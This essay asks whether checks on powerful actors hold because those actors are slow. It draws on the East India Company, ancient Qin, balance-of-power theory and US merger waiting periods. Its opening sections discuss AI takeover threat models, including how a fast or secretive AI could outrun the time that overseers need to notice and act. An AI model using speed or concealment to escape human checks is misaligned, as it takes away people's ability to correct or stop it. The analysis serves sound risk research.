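# Whether the balance of power depends on rivals having time to react

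## The argument that slow organizations can be checked

A balance of power exists when no actor can dominate the rest, because the others can resist it alone or together. The term comes from the study of relations between states. Rivals preserve the balance by balancing, which means arming, forming alliances or otherwise combining against whoever is strongest. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a series of essays on a history blog, explains that weak states keep their independence only while the competition goes on, so they tend to line up against the state that looks closest to winning. European politics followed this pattern from 1500 to 1945. Defense Priorities, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes alliances as one of the basic ways states thwart a bid for domination.

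Within a country, more kinds of actor can restrain a powerful organization. A large company faces competitors, but also regulators, courts, a legislature and a public that can turn against it. These are all checks, meaning things outside an actor's control that can stop, undo or punish its bid for power. Checks often fail in small ways, but no company or state has yet come to dominate all the others. Why this is so has become a pressing question because AI systems may soon act much faster than any human organization. If checks have held mainly because powerful organizations are slow, they may not hold against fast ones.

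### The objection from corporations

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace applies the basic argument for existential risk from AI ("x-risk", the risk of human extinction or something about as final) to corporations. As she sets it out, the argument is that people will probably build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and that such systems could take control of the future, either rapidly or by accumulating resources over time. Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that nearly all of the argument still holds. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would want, and they have far more intelligence at their disposal than any single person. The argument therefore implies that corporations are about to take over the world, which almost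 nobody believes.

Despite this, Grace still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. She argues that something stops corporations, and that anyone making the case for AI risk has to explain what it is and why it would not stop AI too. She offers three possible explanations, none of which concerns speed: corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat; corporations are not smart enough; and they are not coherent enough.

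The example of states makes the objection harder to dismiss. The governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any company, and some governments hold nuclear arsenals. States have done terrible things with their power, but none has ever ruled everyone.

The comparison is older than Grace's essay. In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charlie Stross called corporations "slow AIs", as Boing Boing (2017) reported. He meant it as an attack on companies, which he described as machines that pursue growth above any moral consideration. But the word "slow" also suggests the usual reply to Grace, which is that an organization combines many human minds but does not think any faster than a human.

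AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, bases its reply on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence that comes from speed, from numbers working together, and from quality of thought. Companies come closest to the second kind. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once because those jobs split into human-sized pieces, but no number of employees will write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* likewise argues that speed "does not parallelize". Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a company the size of Microsoft that set out to win at Go in 2010 could have done little more than find its best player and have them play.

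Engineers distinguish throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. A large organization can have very high throughput, but when each decision has to wait for the one before it, its latency is at least as long as that of the people making the decisions, and usually much longer.

This shows only that companies differ from fast AI systems. The stronger claim under test is that organizations have been kept in check because they are slow, which gives everyone else time to notice and respond. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow, because a slow organization might be safe for reasons unrelated to its speed. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) think the danger from AI is real, and in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* they answer Grace's argument about corporations without relying on speed.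 In their view, a corporation is a small group compared with humanity as a whole, and its members only partly agree on what they want and coordinate badly.

### Three meanings of "slow"

People who say that organizations are slow can mean different things, and the differences matter a great deal once AI systems do the work.

The argument may be that organizations are slow because their staff have to read, sleep, hold meetings and wait for answers. If so, the protection comes from human biology and disappears from any part of an organization where fast software replaces the people.

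People who make this argument may mean that rules make organizations slow. Statutes impose notice periods, boards need a quorum, and courts hear both sides, so two organizations with equally quick staff can move at very different speeds. This slowness could persist even if software replaced every employee, provided somebody still enforced the rules. It could also disappear suddenly, without any new technology, if a legislature repealed the rules or an actor ignored them.

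People who make this argument may instead mean that an organization's speed matters only relative to the speed of its checks. Arbital points out that a corporation lives among other corporations of equal size, larger alliances of corporations, governments, an opinionated public and essential trade partners, all of which consist of humans who run at the same speed. On this account, the world would be as safe as it is now if everyone worked ten times faster, but it might not be if only one actor did.

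### The reaction-time condition

The relative version can be put exactly, with a few definitions. The point of no return is the moment after which an actor's gain can no longer be undone at a bearable cost. The reaction window is the time from the first visible sign of a bid for power to its point of no return. Reaction time is what a check needs to notice, to decide and to act, added together. A preventive check is one that works only if it acts before the point of no return, so it must meet this condition:

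notice + decide + act < reaction window

(Checks that work by the threat of punishment afterwards have to survive the bid, but they need not be quick.)

Suppose a firm becomes too powerful to stop 24 months after the first outward sign. Its regulators and rivals need 4 months to notice, 4 to decide what to do and 6 to do it, a total of 14, so they finish with ten months to spare. If only the firm becomes ten times faster, it is too powerful to stop after 2.4 months, before regulators and rivals have noticed anything. If they also become ten times faster, they need 1.4 months and can stop the firm again, but their margin shrinks from ten months to one.

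| | Reaction window (months) | Reaction time (months) | Does the check hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at today's speed | 24 | 14 | Yes |
| Only the firm ten times faster | 2.4 | 14 | No |
| Firm and checks ten times faster | 2.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Firm ten times faster; checks notice and decide ten times faster but act at the old speed | 2.4 | 6.8 | No |

The figures are invented, but with these numbers the firm needs far less than a tenfold advantage to escape its checks. Since 24 divided by 14 is about 1.7, a check fails once the firm has sped up by more than 1.7 times as much as the check has. A check is also limited by its slowest step, as the last row of the table illustrates. A regulator with excellent monitoring software still acts too late if its court procedure takes six months. The firm is limited in the same way. If its thinking speeds up tenfold but it still has to wait for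 factories and experiments, its window shrinks by less than a factor of ten.

Secrecy matters as much as pace, because others can start to react only when they see the first sign of a firm's plans. If the firm hides its plans for the first 20 of the 24 months, others have only four months to check it, even though it has moved no faster.

Whether a slow organization can be checked also depends on how much it tries to take. A fait accompli is a gain completed before others can respond, which leaves them to accept it or try to reverse it. Armies and foreign ministries are slow organizations, yet they regularly carry out faits accomplis. The political scientist Dan Altman has compiled 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 for a book, *Taking Territory*. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the book, large conquests have waned since 1945, but small seizures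 have persisted. The predominant mode of conquest is now to seize a limited region and then try to avoid a war over it. This sometimes fails, though, and Altman traces many post-1945 wars to faits accomplis that the attacker had miscalculated. Still, a slow actor can succeed before others respond if it takes little enough at a time, so the slowness of states protects, at best, against large gains.

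Rivals may also have enough time and not use it. When the check is a coalition, the "decide" step is the doubtful one, because each member would rather another took on the burden. Scholars of alliances call this buck-passing. A coalition whose members spend all the available time waiting for each other to move has failed, and being able to act faster would not have helped.

### Loss of control through speed

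AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's essay, has since presented the worry about pace as a separate argument in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), of which Grace is the main author. The argument has four steps. First, advancing AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. Second, faster change reduces people's ability to meaningfully control events, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and adjust course. Third, events could move so fast that human involvement becomes negligible. Fourth, the future is likely to be bad by human standards if humans are not continually involved in choosing it.

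The source illustrates this with a car. Its stopping distance includes the distance it covers while the driver is reacting, so even perfect brakes are not enough if the driver has no time to use them. On another page, AI Impacts uses the game Tetris, where the pieces fall faster and faster and the player's moves get worse until the game is lost. The car fits the condition above, where a check is either in time or too late. The Tetris example adds that a hurried check may come in time but do the wrong thing.

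"Speed" covers several things here. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace; developers may release new AI systems faster than earlier technologies of similar impact arrived; AI may speed up the invention of other things, including weapons; and society may have to change faster as a result. Only the speed at which an AI system acts directly shortens the time rivals have to react to a single bid for power. The others matter more for whether institutions can keep their procedures up to date. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quote, is concerned with the pace of development, because if little calendar time separates the first significant warning signs from highly capable systems, the evidence has less time to affect research and decisions.

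*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (AI Impacts, 2024) also lists objections, including two serious ones. The first is that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them along with the risks themselves, and, more broadly, that the pace at which humans can participate is not fixed. This is the case in the third row of the table, and whether it describes the future depends on who gets the fast systems and on whether every step of the response speeds up, including hearings and votes. The second objection is that deliberate steering may never have mattered much to the survival of civilizations. If so, a shorter reaction window does little harm, since nobody was doing much with the longer one. Historical cases can help test this, because they show whether people used the time they had.

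The remaining objections are that the claim is too strong. It is unclear whether AI will accelerate progress much more than other classes of technology have. The destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so the burden of proof should be high. The argument also seems to apply to a wide range of technologies, many of which turned out not to deserve the worry. These are fair objections to a forecast of extinction, but they are weaker against the narrower claim that a check can arrive too late.

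### Other reasons why nobody has taken over

Time has competitors as an explanation, and a case is of use only if it could have favoured one of them instead.

Internal disagreement is one possible check on a corporation. The people inside it do not all have the same goals, as Arbital notes, and an executive may pass up a gain for the company to protect their own legal position. If this is what protects everyone else, bids for power should stall inside the corporation before any outsider reacts.

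An organization's dependence on willing staff is a separate check from its slowness, though the two are often confused. Even when leaders agree on a plan and order it, the people who would have to carry it out can refuse. Even a tobacco company's employees would balk at a plan to kill everyone. An organization that ran on obedient software would lose this protection even if the software was slow.

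Law can restrain people by delaying them or by making them fear the penalty. When it works through fear, the speed of the court hardly matters. In Arbital's example, a company might profit from having a rival's chief executive assassinated, but most of the legal risk would fall on the individuals who arranged it.

Another factor is lack of motive. Grace observes that control of the universe would help with nearly all of her many goals, yet she spends very little time trying to get it because it is so expensive and hard. Most companies are presumably in the same position. If so, there should be many occasions when a company could have tried to seize power unwatched and unopposed but didn't.

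Showing that time explains an outcome takes more than a slow actor and a check that held. If the check held, the evidence should identify the step that came in time and what would have been lost had it come later. If the check failed, the evidence should show that the people imposing it were willing and strong enough, and failed only because they acted too late. A check that failed despite having years to spare would count against the idea that time is enough, and one that held with no time at all would count against the idea that time is needed.

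The nine cases below are ordered roughly by how long others had to respond, from decades in British India to seconds on a stock exchange, followed by cases involving AI systems. They are included because both the actor and the check can be given at least approximate times, and because together they cover a very wide range of reaction times. Two cases, an AI project and a set of proposals, lie in the future, so their times are estimates. The nine are not a random sample of bids for power. Most are well known because something went badly wrong or nearly did, and they exclude bids that never began because the would-be bidder expected to fail. Counting how many checks held in these cases therefore can't show how often checks hold in general.

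## The East India Company: overseers months away and rivals who did not combine

The East India Company was a London trading company that came to rule most of India. Charles II had given it the right to wage war on local powers, and it kept soldiers and forts to protect its trade. In 1757 its troops under Robert Clive won the battle of Plassey and installed a ruler of their choice in Bengal. After they won again at Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor, who had little power left beyond his title, granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company spent much of that money on soldiers. Most of them were Indian infantrymen drilled in European tactics, who cost less than half as much as European soldiers, according to Kaushik Roy (2025) in *American War of Independence and British Imperialism in South Asia*. By 1818 the Company had defeated or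 subordinated every large state in India except the Sikh kingdom of the Punjab.

The Company's conquests took sixty-one years, which is slow by modern standards. Its overseers in London said they did not want conquests, and its rivals in India had strong reasons to resist. If slowness keeps organizations in check, either the overseers or the rivals should have stopped the Company.

### Governing Calcutta from London

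The voyage from London to Bengal went round Africa and usually took about six months. The Company's directors and Parliament therefore needed at least a year to hear of an event in India and get an order back, not counting the time they took to decide. It often took nearer two years, because ships had to wait for favourable winds.

Distances inside India added to the delay. The Company governed through three "presidencies" (Bengal, Madras and Bombay), each with its own council and army. James Grant Duff, a Company officer who became a historian of the Marathas, writes in *From 1779 to 1782* that a letter about peace terms left Calcutta on 9 October 1780 and reached Bombay on 13 December. He also writes that Madras made a treaty in April 1779 that it had no legal power to make, and that Calcutta found out the following February.

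Parliament was also slow to decide, partly because the conquests brought in money. In 1767 it began charging the Company £400,000 a year for permission to keep its new territories. Keith's *Speeches and Documents on Indian Policy* describes this arrangement as tacit connivance at misgovernment. Three years later a famine killed about a third of the people of Bengal. Parliament looked for a way to control the Company only after the Company asked to be let off the payment.

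The Regulating Act of 1773 gave the governor of Bengal, Warren Hastings, the new title of governor-general and some authority over Madras and Bombay. It also put him under a council that could outvote him. This was a sensible way to deal with distance, since overseers who lived in Calcutta could react within a day. Three of the new councillors came out from England, took office on 20 October 1774 and opposed Hastings from the first meeting. They outvoted him until one of them died in 1776. But they did not oppose expansion, and they compelled the ruler of Oudh, a state on Bengal's border, to hand over Benares. *Hastings's Administration and the Mahratta War, 1772–1782*, a chapter by the Victorian historian John Clark Marshman, calls Benares the only territory the British gained during Hastings's long administration. Marshman admired Hastings and disliked the councillors, but his account of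 the annexation still shows that overseers who can react quickly may want the same things as the people they oversee.

Parliament also created a Supreme Court in Calcutta without saying where the court's authority ended and the government's began, and the two soon collided, as Marshman recounts in *Hastings's Administration*. Hastings could not really control the other presidencies either. In 1778 Bombay received orders from the directors to respect a peace treaty with the Marathas unless the Marathas tried to evade its terms. Bombay's council, which had never liked the treaty, easily found violations and sent an army towards the Maratha capital that November. The army had to surrender in January. Someone six months away can hardly avoid giving conditional orders, and the person on the spot then decides whether the condition has been met.

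Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further. It declared schemes of conquest in India contrary to the wish, honour and policy of the nation, and forbade aggressive war without the consent of the directors or their secret committee. A new Board of Control of six privy councillors supervised the directors and could recall any officer from India. The law still allowed war in defence of British territory or of allies under imminent threat. Soon afterwards Parliament let the governor-general override his own council, removing the only check on him that did not depend on communication with Britain by ship.

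Richard Wellesley became governor-general in 1798 and set about conquering. His war against Mysore in 1799 lasted about three months, and his war in 1803 against two of the Maratha chiefs, Sindhia and Bhonsle, lasted less than five. London could not have stopped either war, because each ended before news of it could reach London and an order to stop could come back.

Wellesley's whole term, however, lasted seven years, long enough for at least three exchanges of letters with London. If London had objected to the conquest of Mysore, a recall could have reached him by the end of 1800, before he fought the Marathas. According to Keith, the directors' approval of his policy was doubtful from the start, but they did not secure his recall until 1805, when they had grown tired of the policy. His successors were instructed to keep the peace and largely did so, but Britain kept most of what he had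 taken.

Wellesley's predecessor, Sir John Shore, worked under the same law at the same distance from London, and he obeyed that law strictly. In 1795 he stood aside while the Marathas defeated the Nizam of Hyderabad, who had recently been the Company's ally. Distance therefore can't explain why Wellesley conquered and Shore did not, but it does explain why London, once it had sent out a man who wanted conquests, could not stop him from winning the first of them.

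Punishing governors afterwards might have worked where prevention could not, because punishment does not have to be quick. Parliament tried this with Warren Hastings, whose impeachment trial opened in February 1788 and ended in acquittal in April 1795. A governor who reached India three years later had little reason to fear the same treatment.

### Conquests that nobody at home had ordered

Other empires had the same trouble with distant agents. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson measured how often agents on the edge of an empire planned and carried out conquests without authorization from the capital, which he calls inadvertent expansion. He compiled 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took territory by coercion, counting only territory that someone else inhabited or claimed and that the conqueror meant to keep. He coded an acquisition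 as intentional if the head of government or a senior minister had authorized it in advance. He coded it as inadvertent only if a primary source or at least two secondary sources showed that nobody in the capital had authorized it in advance.

Of the 251 cases Anderson could classify, 55 (22 per cent) were inadvertent. The data begin too late to include Wellesley, but the 55 include the Company's final defeat of the Marathas in 1818 and its later conquests of Sind and the Punjab. The true share may be higher, since governments that have lost control of their agents tend to hide it.

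Inadvertent acquisitions made up 38 per cent of the total where the territory had no station connected to the global telegraph network, and 8 per cent where it had one. Because the telegraph might merely stand in for later dates or shorter distances, Anderson controlled for both, as well as for wartime, the strength of the state's institutions, its type of government and its relative power. With these controls, a telegraph station still lowered the probability that an acquisition was inadvertent by about 23 percentage points.

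This is good evidence that slow communication lets agents escape their overseers, but weaker evidence that fast communication protects anyone else. In Anderson's data, capitals had authorized 121 of the 131 acquisitions that took place where there was a telegraph. A government with a telegraph could prevent wars it did not want, but it could also order wars it did want, and the people living in the territory lost it whether or not the capital had approved. Because the data leave out failed attempts, they can't show whether the telegraph made conquest rarer overall.

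A fast connection did not always give the capital control either. In ten cases, agents acted without authorization even though they could be reached by telegraph. The best known is Japan's conquest of Manchuria, which its Kwantung Army began in 1931. The government in Tokyo could reach its officers quickly enough, but the army had become too independent to obey.

Agents presented most of these conquests to their own government as faits accomplis, and Anderson also asks why governments accept them. The resources have already been spent, supporters at home rally to the men on the frontier, and giving the land back looks humiliating. Danger from abroad overcomes these pressures. In 1881 Russia returned the Ili region to China after occupying it for nearly ten years, because ministers in St Petersburg feared a war over it. The Russian government was slow to act, but it could still undo the gain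 ten years on with losses it could bear.

London had no such reason in 1799. France was the only other great power with a serious stake in India, and Roy notes that the Revolution had put it out of action there for the time being, which left the Indian states as the remaining rivals.

### The coalition of 1780 and how it broke up

The Company faced three large rivals. The Marathas were a confederacy whose nominal leader, the Peshwa, was based at Pune, while the houses of Sindhia, Holkar, Bhonsle and Gaekwad ruled their own lands and kept their own armies. Mysore, under its able military ruler Haidar Ali, and Hyderabad, under the Nizam, were in the south. All three had decades to see what the Company was doing, and their messages took weeks rather than months.

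The Company's rivals did react. Late in 1779 Warren Hastings learned that the Nizam, Haidar Ali and all the Maratha leaders except the Gaekwad had formed an alliance to drive the British out of India. They planned to attack the three presidencies at once. Sindhia, Holkar and the Peshwa's army would attack Bombay, Haidar Ali would invade the territory around Madras, and Bhonsle would march on Bengal. Marshman thought the British in India had never been in greater danger.

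Separate grievances, as well as fear of the Company, brought them together. The Pune government was angry that Bombay kept supporting a rival claimant to the office of Peshwa. The Nizam resented the unauthorized Madras treaty, which put his brother under British protection. Haidar Ali had lost the port through which he received French supplies, and he joined only after the Marathas had recognized his conquest of former Maratha land. Because their grievances differed, Hastings had a chance to settle each one separately.

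He began with the Nizam. When the government in Calcutta finally heard of the Madras treaty in February 1780, it annulled the treaty, which did much to calm the Nizam. Later the British told the other courts that the Mughal emperor had granted Haidar Ali the whole Deccan, the southern plateau on which Hyderabad lies. Grant Duff calls this report fictitious, but the Nizam believed it and turned against Haidar Ali, his ally.

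Bhonsle had never wanted the war. He had sent 30,000 horsemen towards Bengal in October 1779 to keep up appearances with his allies, but had them take seven months over the journey so that Hastings would understand he did not want to fight. Grant Duff had little doubt that they could have plundered Bengal, but Hastings bought them off with 1.6 million rupees and help in raising a loan. Bhonsle's son, who commanded them, also promised 2,000 horsemen for the war against Haidar Ali.

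Sindhia held out until the war reached his own lands. In March 1781 a British force surprised his camp at night and captured much of his artillery. He stood to lose everything, and he suspected that his rivals at Pune would be secretly pleased. On 13 October he signed a separate peace and offered to mediate between the Company and its other opponents. This led to the Treaty of Salbai in May 1782, in which the Marathas promised to make Haidar Ali give back his conquests. The Pune government had earlier refused any peace that left Haidar out. It delayed ratification until December, after he had died, and Mysore fought on without Pune until 1784.

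The coalition partly succeeded. At Salbai the Company returned everything it had taken from the Marathas since 1776, and the two did not fight again for about twenty years. But the Company never faced such a broad alliance again.

| War | Who fought the Company | What the other Indian powers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–84 | Mysore; most of the Marathas until 1782 | Hyderabad and Bhonsle dropped out; the Gaekwad sided with the Company |
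| 1790–92 | Mysore | The Peshwa and Hyderabad joined the Company |
| 1799 | Mysore | Hyderabad joined the Company |
| 1803 | Sindhia and Bhonsle | Holkar stood aside; the Peshwa had accepted the Company's terms |
| 1804–05 | Holkar | Sindhia and Bhonsle had already lost |
| 1817–18 | The Peshwa, Bhonsle and Holkar | Sindhia stayed out; Hyderabad sided with the Company |

### Why they did not combine again

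The economists Mandar Oak and Anand Swamy argue in *Commitment and Conquest* (2009) that Indian rulers did not combine against the Company because its promises to them were more believable than their promises to one another. They point out that the Company's military strength was also a disadvantage, because it should have frightened the rulers into combining. They disagree with earlier historians, who said the rulers were too short-sighted to see the long-term threat.

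Three years later, in *Myopia or strategic behavior?* (2012), they traced this to Pitt's India Act. They studied the negotiations before the war of 1790 and found that the Company's allies had chosen it deliberately, because Parliament had limited unprovoked aggression and the Company had changed its behaviour, making it a safer partner. Its conduct at the time fits this account. According to *From 1787 to 1792*, another chapter of Grant Duff's history, the Pune government proposed a defensive alliance and the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, declined. He agreed to one only after Haidar Ali's son and successor, Tipu Sultan, had attacked Travancore, which was under the Company's protection. Tipu had also been attacking the Marathas and threatening the Nizam, so he was the more immediate danger to both.

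If Oak and Swamy are right, a law that Parliament meant to restrain the Company also weakened the restraint from its rivals. The Marathas and the Nizam could relax because London had forbidden the Company to conquer them, but London could enforce this only after a delay of a year or more, and only if it chose to. The assurance lost most of its value when Wellesley arrived in 1798. By then Mysore, the Marathas' strongest possible partner, had lost one war to an alliance that included them.

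The Marathas were also fighting each other. During the war of 1780, Sindhia kept the minister who ran the Pune government compliant by letting him fear that Sindhia might join the British. In 1802 Holkar drove the Peshwa out of his capital, and the Peshwa accepted the Company's protection and terms to return. Wellesley attacked Sindhia and Bhonsle the following year.

Coalitions matter less in some explanations. Tirthankar Roy's *Rethinking the origins of British India* (2013) treats the Company as the only state of the period with a successful system for turning taxes into military power, and so attributes much of its success to the revenue it could raise. On this view, the Company might have beaten even a united opposition, at least by the end. Kaushik Roy calls the war of 1780–84 France's last chance to destroy British rule. If the Indian powers lost their chance at roughly the same time,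 they had about twenty-seven years after Plassey to act, rather than sixty-one.

The rivals still had far more time than they needed. Their planned attack on three presidencies shows that they could notice the danger, agree on a response and begin to carry it out. But they had no way to keep any one rival from making a private settlement. More time might even have hurt them, because it would have given Hastings longer to bargain with each in turn.

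A critic could fairly object that the reaction window looks longer in hindsight than it did at the time. In 1765 the Company was a tax collector in one region, and for decades afterwards it was one of several strong powers in India, some of which were seizing land at least as eagerly. A ruler at Pune in 1785 could not easily have known which neighbour would end up controlling India.

### Balancing and its failure elsewhere

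*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues 2007) draws on eight case studies from outside modern Europe, published in full in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007). The cases include the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities' struggle with Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. In these cases, as in India under the Company, one state often came to dominate the others and stayed dominant. Where this did not happen, balancing was seldom the main reason. Conquerors were more often held back because they could not govern what they had taken, or because new states arrived from outside the region.

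The paper attributes failures of balancing partly to buck-passing and partly to uncertainty about which state is the would-be conqueror. A few more years do not remove either difficulty.

The Chinese case ran even longer than the Indian one. Qin was one of seven large states competing for supremacy. In the mid-fourth century BCE it began the reforms that made it strong, but it conquered the other six only between 230 and 221 BCE. Those states recognized the threat and formed several alliances against Qin, some of which won battles. Qin broke up the alliances by offering separate deals and bribing officials at rival courts. In her chapter on China, *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007), Victoria Hui argues that a state which reforms itself and divides its enemies can overcome the forces meant to restrain it.

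In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), Randall Schweller uses "underbalancing" to describe a threatened state that does not recognize a clear danger, does nothing about it, or does far too little. He explains it by domestic politics. Leaders may disagree about the threat or be divided among themselves, the society may be split, and a weak government may fear that arming or going to war will bring it down. His examples include Britain and France between the world wars. The Marathas fit the description well, since their leaders often had more to fear from each other than from the Company.

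Defenders of balance-of-power theory have several replies, including Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's response to Wohlforth and his co-authors, *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (2009). One reply is that Kenneth Waltz, whose version of the theory is the best known, never claimed that states always balance in time. He expected balances to form again after someone upsets them. Another reply limits the theory's scope. Jack Levy and William Thompson found in 2010 that European states tended to combine against the strongest land power but not against the leading sea power, which is less able to invade its neighbours. The Company came from a sea power, but by the 1790s its Indian rivals were facing a large army.

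Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject, including the volume of case studies, and summarized his conclusions in the blog post *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*. He thinks the evidence rules out the strong versions of the theory. He thinks a weak version might still hold, but only if it separates the pressures on states to balance from any prediction that a balance will result.

Waltz's reply is the most relevant to time, because it allows a state to win everything as long as its dominance does not last. Qin's empire collapsed within fifteen years of its final victory, and several of the old states briefly reappeared. But the Han dynasty reunited the country within a few years and ruled for most of the next four centuries.

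## Mergers and takeover bids: laws that make companies wait

American merger law requires companies planning a large merger to tell the federal government in advance and then wait while officials decide whether to object. The East India Company's directors had no such power over their governors in India. They usually heard of a war after it had begun, and they could not make a governor wait for their answer. Other rules impose delays for a similar purpose, including trading halts on stock exchanges and the stages a bill passes through in parliament. Researchers can study merger law unusually well because Congress outlawed harmful mergers decades before it made companies wait, and later exempted some companies from waiting.

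A merger is a much smaller bid for power than the conquest of Bengal, since at worst it gives one company control of a market. But companies carry out thousands of mergers a year, so researchers can make statistical comparisons that are impossible with wars.

### Merging first and arguing later

The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it, but for six decades no general rule required companies to tell them about a merger beforehand. Senator Philip Hart complained in 1975 that the agencies learned of mergers from the newspapers and could miss a deal if the *Wall Street Journal* did, according to the economist Thomas Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*. People called deals made quickly and quietly midnight mergers. Companies had good reason to make them and then drag out any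 lawsuit, says William Baer, a former head of the FTC's competition bureau, whom Alec Stapp quotes in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019).

By the time a court ruled against a merger, the companies might have combined their staff, closed plants and signed new contracts. Lawyers compared separating them to unscrambling eggs. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, courts often declined to undo a merger even when an agency proved it was illegal.

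The standard example is El Paso Natural Gas, a pipeline company that in 1957 bought almost all the shares of its only potential rival in the California market. The government's challenge took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The Court ruled the merger illegal in 1964, but a lower court was still dealing with the break-up in 1972 (*United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company*).

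The Justice Department noticed the El Paso merger quickly and sued within months of the share purchase, although people usually cite the case to show why the agencies need notice. The department had no way to keep the two companies apart while the lawsuit was pending, and El Paso absorbed its rival's pipeline at the end of 1959.

### How the waiting period works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to give notice of deals above a certain size and wait before completing them. The FTC adjusts that size each year. The minimum has been $133.9 million since 17 February 2026, according to *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds, HSR Filing Fees, and Interlocking Directorates*, by the law firm Steptoe & Johnson. For deals between that figure and $535.5 million, companies generally have to file only if one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other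 at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies doesn't matter. Some kinds of deal are exempt whatever their value.

The buyer and the seller each send both agencies a form that describes the deal, their businesses and the industry. They must then wait 30 days before completing the deal. During this time the agencies agree which of them, if either, will investigate. In the year to September 2025 they opened an initial investigation into 9.7 per cent of reported deals.

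An agency that needs to know more sends a "second request", a demand for further documents and data. The companies cannot complete the deal until 30 days after they have substantially complied, and complying often takes months. The agencies sent 41 second requests that year, covering 2.1 per cent of the deals.

To block a merger during the wait, either agency has to ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, which keeps the companies apart while the legal challenge continues. The FTC also has its own administrative court, but it now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. Many cases end without a ruling because the companies drop the deal or sell part of the business to satisfy the agency.

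| Stage | Most mergers | Cash bids for a company's shares |
|---|---|---|
| First wait after filing | 30 days | 15 days |
| If the agency sends a second request | Until both companies comply | Until the buyer complies |
| Second wait | 30 days | 10 days |
| If the agency sues | Until the judge rules on an injunction | Until the judge rules on an injunction |

Companies that close early or fail to file face a penalty of up to $53,088 a day, at the rate set in January 2025. The penalty also covers "gun jumping", when the buyer starts to run the other company before the wait is over. In one recent case, three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because two of them had taken over much of the third's daily business too soon.

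Officials work no faster under the Act, but they learn of a merger almost immediately from the required filing, and the waiting period keeps the merger from becoming irreversible before they have had a chance to decide.

Two purchases by Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart valves, show the difference this makes. Only two companies, JC Medical and JenaValve, were running American clinical trials of a new type of valve for a particular heart condition. Edwards bought JC Medical in July 2024 without filing, and a day later moved to buy JenaValve for $945 million, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The FTC sued to stop the JenaValve purchase in August 2025, and a judge blocked it in January 2026. The process took about eighteen months, but JenaValve was still a separate company, so Edwards could simply abandon the deal.

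Edwards already owned JC Medical, which it had bought for $115 million, just below the filing threshold at the time of $119.5 million. The FTC alleged that part of a separate $25 million acquisition should have counted towards the total, according to another law firm, Davis Polk (2026). Edwards and the seller agreed to pay a combined $12 million, the largest penalty ever for failing to file, but MedTech Dive reports that Edwards still says it obeyed the law.

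### What happened when Congress raised the threshold

A change in 2001 gives much better evidence of how much the Act matters than one pair of deals can. Until then, companies had to report most deals worth more than $10 million to $15 million. Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, and notifications fell by 70 per cent. Congress did not change which mergers were legal, and the agencies could still challenge any merger they found out about.

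Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to measure the effect of the reporting rules. He compared "newly exempt" deals, which companies had to report only before 2001, with larger deals that they had to report throughout. His data run from 1994 to 2011. Within each group he also separated mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to harm competition, from all other mergers. The effect he was looking for is:

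(change in same-industry mergers − change in other mergers, among newly exempt deals) − (the same difference among larger deals)

The first subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all small deals equally, such as cheaper credit. The second removes the effect of anything that made competitors more eager to merge, whatever the size of the deal.

Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero after 2001, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Those among larger deals did not rise in the same way. Wollmann estimates the increase among exempt deals at about 324 mergers a year. In the *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), he uses that figure to estimate that the buyers took over companies with some $53 billion of sales in ten years. The result barely changes when he leaves out software companies or all deals above $150 million.

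The agencies had blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change, so an increase of 324 is far too large to consist of deals they would otherwise have stopped in court. Wollmann concludes that competitors had previously not attempted these mergers because they expected the agencies to object. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann also finds that the number of deals with an unpublished price rose by nearly 50 per cent relative to other deals by 2011. Hiding the price may help a company escape the agencies' attention, but only if it does not have to file.

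Advance notice therefore matters a great deal. The agencies kept their legal powers over newly exempt deals after 2001 and were still using those powers against larger ones. So neither a lack of power nor a general lack of will explains why they stopped investigating the smaller deals.

The study can't isolate the effect of delay, because exempt companies stopped having to file and stopped having to wait on the same day. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need companies that had to report a merger but could complete it immediately. El Paso is roughly such a case, since the government knew about the merger and still could not keep the companies apart, but it is only one case, from a time when courts and agencies worked differently.

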